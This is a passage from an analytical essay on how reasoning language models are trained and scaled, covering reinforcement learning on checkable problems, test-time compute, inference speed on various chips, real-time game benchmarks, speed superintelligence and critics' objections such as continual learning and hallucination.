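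Ring-1T, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, shows how developers train this habit. The Ling Team (2025), in *Every Step Evolves*, describe three stages. They first trained the base model to imitate long worked solutions, nearly half of them in mathematics. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and finally a shorter round of reinforcement learning based on people's preferences, to improve writing, safety and instruction following. The middle stage repeats these steps:

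1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. For Ring-1T it was eight solutions to each of 480 problems, with up to 65,536 tokens per solution.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
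4. It adjusts the parameters to make the solutions with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. They don't have to tell the model to check its work, because solutions that include a check are right more often and so become more common.

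Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, left out the human-written solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to two base models, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. After the first stage, the larger model scored 84% on AIME 2026, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and the smaller one scored 65%. They conclude that scale limits how much this kind of training can achieve, and that the larger model's advantage grows on harder tests. Their table gives little support to the second conclusion, because the smallest of the six gaps they report, 16 points, was on the test where both models scored lowest.

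The first point has better support, but the larger model also uses more than eight times as many parameters for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total size. The gap also narrowed when Tang and colleagues retrained each base model on a cleaned-up selection of solutions, which brought the scores to 88% and 78%.

Training at this size is also fragile. Developers use one program to generate solutions quickly and another to adjust the parameters, and rounding differences make the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token. In a mixture of experts, these differences can even send the same token to different experts. The errors build up until training collapses. To prevent this, the Ling Team ignored tokens whose two probabilities differed too much. When Tang and colleagues tested this method on the 104-billion-parameter model, it only delayed the collapse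 from about 800 training steps to about 2,700, and they used a different correction.

### Many attempts at once

A model can also use extra computation by attempting a problem many times in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, 64 attempts include at least one right answer about 96% of the time. With enough chips, running the attempts in parallel takes little longer than running one, which is useful when time is short. But a person or program still has to pick out the right answer. A majority vote fails if a wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

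OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, reports that o1 scored 74% on the AIME 2024 math exam with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. The older GPT-4o rose only from 9% to 13% with a vote among 64, because the correct answer rarely got the most votes.

OpenAI also ran a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and selected 50, which earned 213 points. Fifty chosen at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions and no selection, the system scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. So the model could already write gold-medal programs in 2024, but neither it nor the scoring system could reliably identify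 them.

### What extra computation buys

OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising in a nearly straight line when computation per answer is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of computation adds about the same number of percentage points, so the second doubling takes twice as much additional computation as the first for the same gain. The logarithmic scale makes these returns look better than they are, and the trend can't continue past 100% accuracy.

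In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether extra computation while answering could replace a larger model. They tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. The model could revise its answer repeatedly, or search among partial solutions using a second model trained to score each step. Revising worked best on easier problems and searching on harder ones. Choosing the method to suit the problem worked as well as generating many answers and taking the best, and used about a quarter of the computation.

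They then compared the small model with one 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as use does, so the small model can spend

14 + 39 × (training tokens ÷ tokens written in use)

times as much on each answer. If the developer expects people to generate a tenth as many tokens as the model was trained on, the small model gets about 400 times the larger one's budget per answer. If people will generate ten times as many, it gets only 18 times. Snell and colleagues found that the small model often won on easy and intermediate problems, especially when its budget was large. On the hardest problems, extra reasoning helped very little and the computation was better spent on pretraining. Reasoning can therefore make up for size, but mainly on problems the model already solves some of the time.

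Recent results from trillion-parameter models show a similar pattern. Tang and colleagues trained their larger model to work at three levels of effort, and users choose one in their instructions.

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

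HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and IMOAnswerBench uses olympiad-style problems. The first increase in effort, by a factor of 3.4, adds 17 to 22 points, while the next, by a factor of 2.6, adds 1 to 4. Tang and colleagues partly attribute the smaller second gain to their training, which had few very long examples and taught all three effort levels at once. The same model scored 93.2% on AIME before that training stage, so its size alone doesn't set the limit at high effort.

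Ring-1T's results also make it hard to attribute much to its trillion parameters. The table shows some of the Ling Team's comparisons with two smaller open models and with GPT-5.

| Test | Ring-1T (1T) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Qwen3 (235B) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | 55.9% | 40.6% | 48.1% | 65.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.6% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
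| Aider (editing code) | 78.6% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 95.5% |

Ring-1T is clearly ahead of the smaller models on the puzzles, about level in mathematics, and behind in science and code editing. Its most impressive result was on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six problems at the first attempt using only written reasoning, enough for a silver medal. On the sixth problem it answered 4,048 instead of 2,112, the same mistake Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made, and a vote among models won't correct a mistake they all make.

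### When longer reasoning fails

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3.

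On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the answer early and went on exploring wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. Past a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help.

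In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The researchers marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles, a serious mistake that invalidates those cases. Lawsen also argues that long Tower of Hanoi solutions strain the limit on output, and quotes a model's statement that it was stopping to keep the answer short. When he asked for a program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle instead, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

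The argument about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, the nine-disk puzzle needs about 5,100 tokens, less than a tenth of the 64,000 allowed, and most models had already failed on smaller ones. He suggests they stopped by choice, which may be true but is hard to distinguish from being unable to continue. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without an error. He also ran few trials, and he says Claude Opus did most of the writing.

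In practice, the program matters more, since nobody needs a language model to write out each disk move. Apple's results still show that more time to think did not always lead the models of early 2025 to think more or answer better.

In other cases, longer reasoning makes the answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models simple questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, surrounded by irrelevant probabilities. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant numbers in their answers. OpenAI's models did this less but tended to treat a question as a famous problem that it only resembled. Because the tests were designed to cause trouble, they are little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show that a model given more time won't always do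 at least as well.

### Who pays for longer answers

A company pays for pretraining once, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that much of the progress since o1 came at this recurring cost. He estimated from OpenAI's charts that going from 20% to 80% on AIME took about 100 times more computation per answer, and that reinforcement learning alone would need about 10,000 times more training to produce the same gain. On this view, reinforcement learning helped largely by letting models make good use of longer answers.

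Epoch AI's price data seem to show the opposite. In 2025 it found that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously estimate that the underlying computing cost falls at least fourfold a year, and they cite estimates of 5- to 13-fold for prices. If the cost falls fourfold a year, then after about 3.3 years a hundred times as much reasoning will cost no more than the original amount did at the start.

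The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed ability, while Ord tracks the price of reaching a new one. An ability that only very long reasoning can produce is expensive at first and then becomes cheap, but by then the newest abilities are expensive in turn. Today's best answers could therefore be cheap by 2029. They won't necessarily arrive faster, because many of the savings come from serving more people at once, which slows down the response to each person.

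### The arithmetic of speed

A model reads a prompt quickly because it can process all the tokens together. It writes slowly because each new token depends on the one before, and for every token the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, or 32 gigabytes at eight bits each. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reads about 8 terabytes per second, so fetching them takes 4 milliseconds. This sets a limit of

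8,000 GB per second ÷ 32 GB per token = 250 tokens per second

for one user. The arithmetic itself takes only about 14 microseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. At that speed, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take 80 seconds. A dense trillion-parameter model would manage 8 tokens per second and take about 42 minutes. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters at four bits, would manage about 150.

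Tang and colleagues' model has three effort levels: low, medium and high. With 63 billion active parameters at eight bits, it can generate at most about 127 tokens per second, so the three levels take about 19, 64 and 164 seconds per problem. Going from medium to high effort adds 100 seconds and raises accuracy on AIME 2026 by 0.6 percentage points. A driver takes perhaps a second and a half to notice a hazard and brake. In that time the model could write about 190 tokens, less than a tenth of what it uses at low effort.

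**Many chips.** Assuming a single chip is a simplification, since a Blackwell chip can hold less than a fifth of a trillion-parameter model at eight bits. inclusionAI's example set-up for Ling-1T uses four machines with eight chips each. Each machine holds a quarter of the layers and divides every layer among its chips. The machines work on a token one after another, so only eight chips are reading parameters for that token at any moment. For Kimi K2, eight chips would cut the reading time to half a millisecond and raise the limit to 2,000 tokens per second.

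The chips also have to combine their results about twice per layer. If each exchange takes an assumed 10 microseconds, the 61 layers of Kimi K2 add 1.2 milliseconds per token, and the limit falls to about 580 tokens per second. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading the weights but not the time spent on exchanges, so it soon yields little extra speed.

**Batching.** Companies usually process many conversations together rather than give eight chips to one user, so each parameter the chips fetch is used for several people. This helps less in a mixture of experts when the batch is small, because different conversations need different experts. Kimi K2 uses 8 of its 384 selectable experts for each token. If the router chose at random, 64 conversations would together need about 74% of the experts in each layer. The table gives the resulting limits for eight chips, ignoring communication between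 chips and the memory each conversation uses.

| Conversations at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 GB | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 64 | 740 GB | 86 | 5,500 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 GB | 64 | 65,500 |

Serving 1,024 people at once produces about 33 times as many tokens from the same chips as serving one, but each person waits about 31 times as long. A company selling the service therefore has a strong reason to serve many people at once, even though this slows the response each person gets. For example, NVIDIA said in March 2025 that eight Blackwell chips could run DeepSeek-R1 at more than 250 tokens per second for a single user or produce more than 30,000 tokens per second in total.

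Cerebras makes wafer-scale processors, each the size of a dinner plate, and stores a model's parameters on the processor. The processor can read them about 2,600 times as fast as a Blackwell chip reads its memory. Each processor holds only 44 gigabytes, so a trillion parameters at eight bits would need at least 23 of them. On Cerebras hardware, Artificial Analysis measured 969 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in 2024, and about 2,500 for Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model, in 2025. Both models have well under half of the trillion parameters in the claim.

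**Speculative decoding.** A small, fast model can guess the next few tokens, and the large model can then check them all in one pass, as it would read a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model guesses k tokens, each pass produces on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, that is 3.4 tokens per pass. The method doesn't change the quality of the output, because the checking rule preserves the large model's probabilities. A sparse model gains less, since five tokens need more experts than one. With random routing, Kimi K2 would read about 110 gigabytes per pass instead of 32, which cancels the saving in memory traffic almost exactly. It would still need fewer exchanges between chips, and in practice neighbouring tokens probably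 share some experts.

Measured speeds on ordinary services are much lower than these limits. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's own service took 0.0473 seconds per token, or 21 tokens per second. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, Artificial Analysis measured about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's standard service in November 2025 and about 50 on a more expensive one. Groq, another maker of chips with fast on-chip memory, listed about 200 tokens per second for an earlier Kimi K2 that year.

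| Model and service | Parameters | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, standard service | 1T | 8 | 42 minutes |
| DeepSeek's service | 671B | 21 | 16 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, faster service | 1T | 50 | 7 minutes |
| Kimi K2 on Groq | 1T | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 on Cerebras | 405B | 969 | 21 seconds |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras | 400B | 2,500 | 8 seconds |

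These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and the best services of late 2026 are probably faster. NVIDIA's next chips, Rubin, have nearly three times Blackwell's memory bandwidth, which would raise the one-chip limit for Kimi K2 to almost 700 tokens per second. Even so, a trillion-parameter model that reasons at length takes several seconds to several minutes to respond, which is fast enough for amateur chess or a colleague's question but too slow for driving in traffic.

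Shorter reasoning may save as much time as faster chips. On AIME problems that all five models solved, Tang and colleagues' model used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of its four competitors. Halving the number of tokens saves as much time as doubling the speed of generating them, and it costs less.

### Games that don't wait

Most tests of reasoning pause while the model thinks. Wen and colleagues built three games that don't. In *Freeway*, the model crosses a road full of cars. In *Snake*, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In *Overcooked*, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. The game advances one step each time the model writes a fixed number of tokens, set between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing straight ahead. Counting tokens instead of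 seconds makes the results independent of the hardware.

The experiment compared three players. The reactive player used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The planning player used DeepSeek-R1, which could reason for several steps and then carry out a series of moves. AgileThinker, a combined system, ran both at once and let the reactive model read the planner's unfinished reasoning just before each move. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each setting had 32 games.

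As the games got harder at a fixed pace, the reactive player's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50. As the pace increased at a fixed difficulty, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The planner typically worked out a good route for a position that no longer existed. In one game, it drove the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the planner was reasoning. Cutting the planner's reasoning short was worse than not reasoning, with a score of 0.01 against the reactive player's 0.39. The planner usually ran out of tokens before reaching a decision.

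Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock.

| Player | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In this version, the game took one step every six minutes. A child plays *Snake* at several steps per second, so "real time" here means only that the game continues while the model reasons. Much of the delay comes from the slow service. At 2,500 tokens per second, the same 8,000 tokens would take about three seconds, which is still too slow for arcade games but fast enough for many conversations and some kinds of control. The models are also from early 2025, though Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with proprietary models.

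In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) doubt that speed is the main problem. They point out that developers train reasoning models on tasks that wait for an answer, so training gives the models no incentive to learn when to stop thinking. They trained Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, on *Snake* and the road-crossing game *Frogger*, with as few as 50 tokens per step. They added, in turn, practice in games that keep moving, new observations inserted while the model is still reasoning, and a pace that starts slowly and speeds up. The scores below are for *Snake*, on the kinds of task used in training.

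| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Games that keep moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Also new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Also a gradually increasing pace | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The fully trained model scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60 on a *Snake* task it had not practised, so part of the skill carried over. It also did better than a model trained to act without reasoning, even at the fastest pace. A version of AgileThinker built from the same small model did far worse, averaging 18% on the unfamiliar tasks.

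This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that fast reasoning comes automatically with size and good hardware. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to ration its thinking, which 671-billion-parameter models without such training could not do. The two studies used different paces and versions of the games, so they don't show that the small model would beat the large ones. The small model is also much faster. With 16-bit parameters it reads 8 gigabytes per token, so one Blackwell chip could write 50 tokens in 50 milliseconds, while Kimi K2 would need 200 milliseconds. Nobody seems to have published the same training for a trillion-parameter model. The training might work very well, but for a game like *Snake* the extra parameters would mostly slow the model down.

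### Whether speed could make a superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as a human-level mind run much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Such a mind would outdo people by having far more ideas in the same time, even if a person could have had any one of them.

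Genewein and colleagues also list internal speed as an advantage of digital minds, because more computing power can make them think faster or do more thinking in parallel, and nothing comparable is possible for a brain.

Current models already produce words much faster than people speak. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, so a model writing 250 tokens per second is about 75 times as fast, and one writing 2,500 is about 750 times as fast. Speech is a poor measure of thought, because much thinking never becomes words. Still, if a model's reasoning were as good as an expert's, word for word, a factor of 75 would exceed the tenfold advantage that Genewein and colleagues suggest for superintelligence.

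Most of the argument depends on that condition. In 1993 the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not. Under the formula for parallel attempts, too, if the chance of success on each try is zero, it is still zero after a million tries. If the chance is small but real, speed helps a great deal, provided that the system can recognise a success. A fast model can try thousands of proofs and let a computer check them. It can also produce thousands of business plans in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to find the good one, and a mistaken belief about the market will affect all of them.

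This objection is strong against the claim as stated, because a faster chip would make a trillion-parameter model respond sooner without correcting its misjudgments of what the user intends. It is weaker against the value of speed in general, because people solve hard problems partly by having time to notice their mistakes, look things up and start again. A model that does those things well would give better answers in the same amount of time if it ran faster. The training results above suggest that models can learn to do this, at least on problems with checkable answers.

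The other main objection is that thinking is only part of most work. Computer engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law for this situation. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 75 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
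| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 43 | 99 |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or a committee to meet, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. A drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, which would seem almost endless to Bostrom's fast mind.

The share of time spent waiting isn't fixed, though. Dario Amodei, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, agrees that experiments and institutions would limit even very capable AI, but expects it to get around some of those limits by designing better experiments and needing fewer of them. He guessed that systems thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as people could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. Genewein and colleagues mention a more extreme case, described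 by Marcus Hutter, in which digital minds live in a virtual world. As that world speeds up, the physical world seems to them to slow almost to a stop, and more computers are the only thing they would have to wait for from outside.

Speed should therefore matter most in fields where the work is nearly all thinking and a computer can check the result. Mathematics fits this description almost perfectly, as does much of programming. In medicine, construction or diplomacy, a system that thought 75 times as fast as the people it worked with would spend most of its time waiting for them.

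## What critics say scaling cannot supply

Several well-known researchers think that language models have problems that neither size nor speed will fix, such as forgetting each day's work by the next morning. A person who did that would be a poor employee, however fast they thought. Most of the researchers' objections date from 2025 or earlier, and some have already been tested against the systems of 2026.

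### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, illustrated the problem in a June 2025 essay with a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play and makes mistakes. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to another student who has never touched a saxophone. However good the notes become, nobody will learn to play by reading them. Patel thinks working with a language model is much the same. Users can improve their instructions, but the model starts every session with the same parameters, so it never builds up the knowledge of customers, colleagues and past mistakes that makes a person far more useful after six months than on the first day.

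Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that October that this and other missing abilities would take about a decade to work through. He also thinks that models memorise too much, and that a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters might be enough to reason well if it could look facts up. If he is right, a trillion parameters is about a thousand times as many as a model needs to reason well.

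Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal, so nothing that happens can show it to be wrong. He wants machines to learn as animals do, by acting and adjusting to the results throughout their lives. People often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling because it argues that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. But language models depend heavily on human knowledge, and Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

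The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the parameters after release. Unfortunately, a network that trains only on new material tends to lose old skills, since the same parameters serve both. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced it by making important parameters harder to change. Their method minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

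L(θ) is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old training. Fᵢ estimates how much the old skill depends on that parameter, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty for changing parameters. If F is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 from its old value adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. The network therefore learns mainly by changing parameters that matter little to the old skill, and may run short of them after many tasks.

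More recent methods have had partial success. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write its own study notes on a passage, and then updated its parameters using the notes. It later answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% when they trained it on the passage itself. But it got worse at earlier passages as it studied more.

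The companies mainly reply that a model can learn a great deal without changing its parameters. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and a context of about a million tokens might be enough for most purposes. Someone who takes in 150 words a minute for four hours a day gets through 36,000 words, or about 48,000 tokens, so a million tokens would hold roughly 21 working days. The model could therefore keep everything from its first month in context, but Patel's complaint is mostly about the months after that. Notes and search tools can extend this period only if someone knew at the time what would be worth writing down.

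Some work needs less memory than it seems to. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted port of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In a job like that, the code records what the agents have done, and its tests show what is still wrong. The software company Cursor has shown that learning after release is practical for a narrow task. In 2025 it updated its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted, and reported a 28% higher acceptance rate.

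The critics are still right that the leading models don't retain what they learn as people do, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among current weaknesses. But the critics underestimated how much long, valuable work a model can do without it. Solving continual learning could also have dramatic effects, because copies of a program can share their experience. Patel argues that if copies of a model learned every job in the economy at once and pooled what they learned, the model would soon be something like a superintelligence, even if its algorithms never improved again.

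### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks that text contains too little information about the world. By his figures, a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read about 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 20 megabytes per second arriving through the eyes:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

That is nearly sixty times as much. Writers also leave out what every reader already knows. A 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) similarly says that common sense has to come from interaction. It adds that watching video isn't enough, because a passive viewer doesn't learn what its own actions would do.

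LeCun doesn't want a model to predict every pixel of a video, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In his alternative, called JEPA, one network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a hidden part. A third network tries to predict the second list from the first. The lists can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of the leaves. But the first two networks could also produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions always correct but useless, so researchers let the second network's weights move only slowly toward the first's.

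This approach has produced some good results. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one test, a JEPA model made larger prediction errors on the impossible clip 98% of the time, while the video-capable language models they tried did little better than chance. Later that year, Meta trained a larger version on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, picking up and placing objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but probably too unreliable for household use.

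LeCun's best-known prediction about language models was wrong. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering this correctly by the end of that year. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he thought, at least indirectly.

There is also direct evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of the process that generates it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. In the experiment on planetary orbits described earlier, the model learned a set of shortcuts instead, so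 learning to predict does not always produce a good world model.

LeCun's comparison with a child is weaker than the factor of sixty suggests. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the bytes contain much less information than their number implies, and people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent with far less data. Leading models also train on images now, and many on video, so an argument about text alone no longer fully applies to them. His case is strongest for robots. The AAAI report says that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though it saw no intrinsic obstacle to doing so. Clumsiness would matter little if superintelligence is defined by cognitive tasks alone, but it might disqualify a system if the definition is "smarter than any human at anything".

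### Reliability and generalisation

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and badly on others, and that more data only widens the range of cases they handle well. He wanted developers to combine networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary computer programs do.

GPT-4 came out a year later and was a large improvement, so this was wrong as a general forecast. But a milder version was right until the long plateau in OpenAI's prediction error ended in 2026.

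Many researchers agreed with Marcus about symbols. In the AAAI report's survey, 62% of those who answered a question on the subject thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. A few months after the report came out, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. Symbolic programs have become important as tools that models use to run code and check proofs. Marcus can reasonably claim some credit for this, but these tools do much less than half of the reasoning.

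His complaint about hallucination, the habit of making up facts, has held up better. In 2024 he predicted that there would be no robust solution that year, and there still isn't one. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, argue that part of the cause is how people grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, it always pays to guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

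p − 9(1 − p)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 90%.

On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 24% right answers and 75% wrong ones, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. Counting only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although most users would be much better off with the newer model. The drop in wrong answers suggests that hallucination can be reduced a lot without a new kind of AI. Genewein and colleagues agree that hallucination has lessened with each generation, but they still list it among the problems that might need major changes.

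Marcus has also bet on his view. He and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, chose ten tasks, including a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and a book worthy of a Pulitzer. Marcus wins unless AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Ilya Sutskever's criticism is more surprising, because he did as much as anyone to make scaling popular. In a November 2025 interview, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought another age of research was beginning, mainly because models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*).

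Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career. Models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. This would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

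After many people took him to mean that scaling was finished, he clarified that it would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute him, especially as OpenAI attributes it to research as well as computing power. His point about learning from few examples also stands, since no developer has come close to training a comparable model on only as much text as a person reads in a lifetime. The best evidence against him is that models became much better in 2026 at unfamiliar games that give no instructions, but these games were small worlds with clear ways to win.

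### New concepts

Genewein and colleagues discuss what they call the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by observing and experimenting. A language model gets those concepts ready-made from what people wrote, and may be able to recombine them but not form new ones. If so, any superhuman ability it has would come from speed and memory.

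They illustrate this by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but nearly all people of that period would have failed too, and it took humanity over two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein. The example shows that the task is hard, but it doesn't show that people have an ability that models lack.

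Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, offers a more practical version. He asks whether a system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no. This would be difficult to test on a trillion-parameter model. Researchers in Zurich who train models on historical text have collected about 600 billion tokens, some from well after Einstein's discovery. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a dense model with only about 30 billion parameters.

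The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing way of thinking, such as a new move in Go. Transformative creativity creates a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two groups.

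By 2026, the work cited as new results from AI models included an OpenAI proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. It also included candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long some logic problems must take to solve. These refutations are unconfirmed, and claims of this kind have been wrong before. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. The prediction that models would only repeat known results has failed, though each new claim still needs checking.

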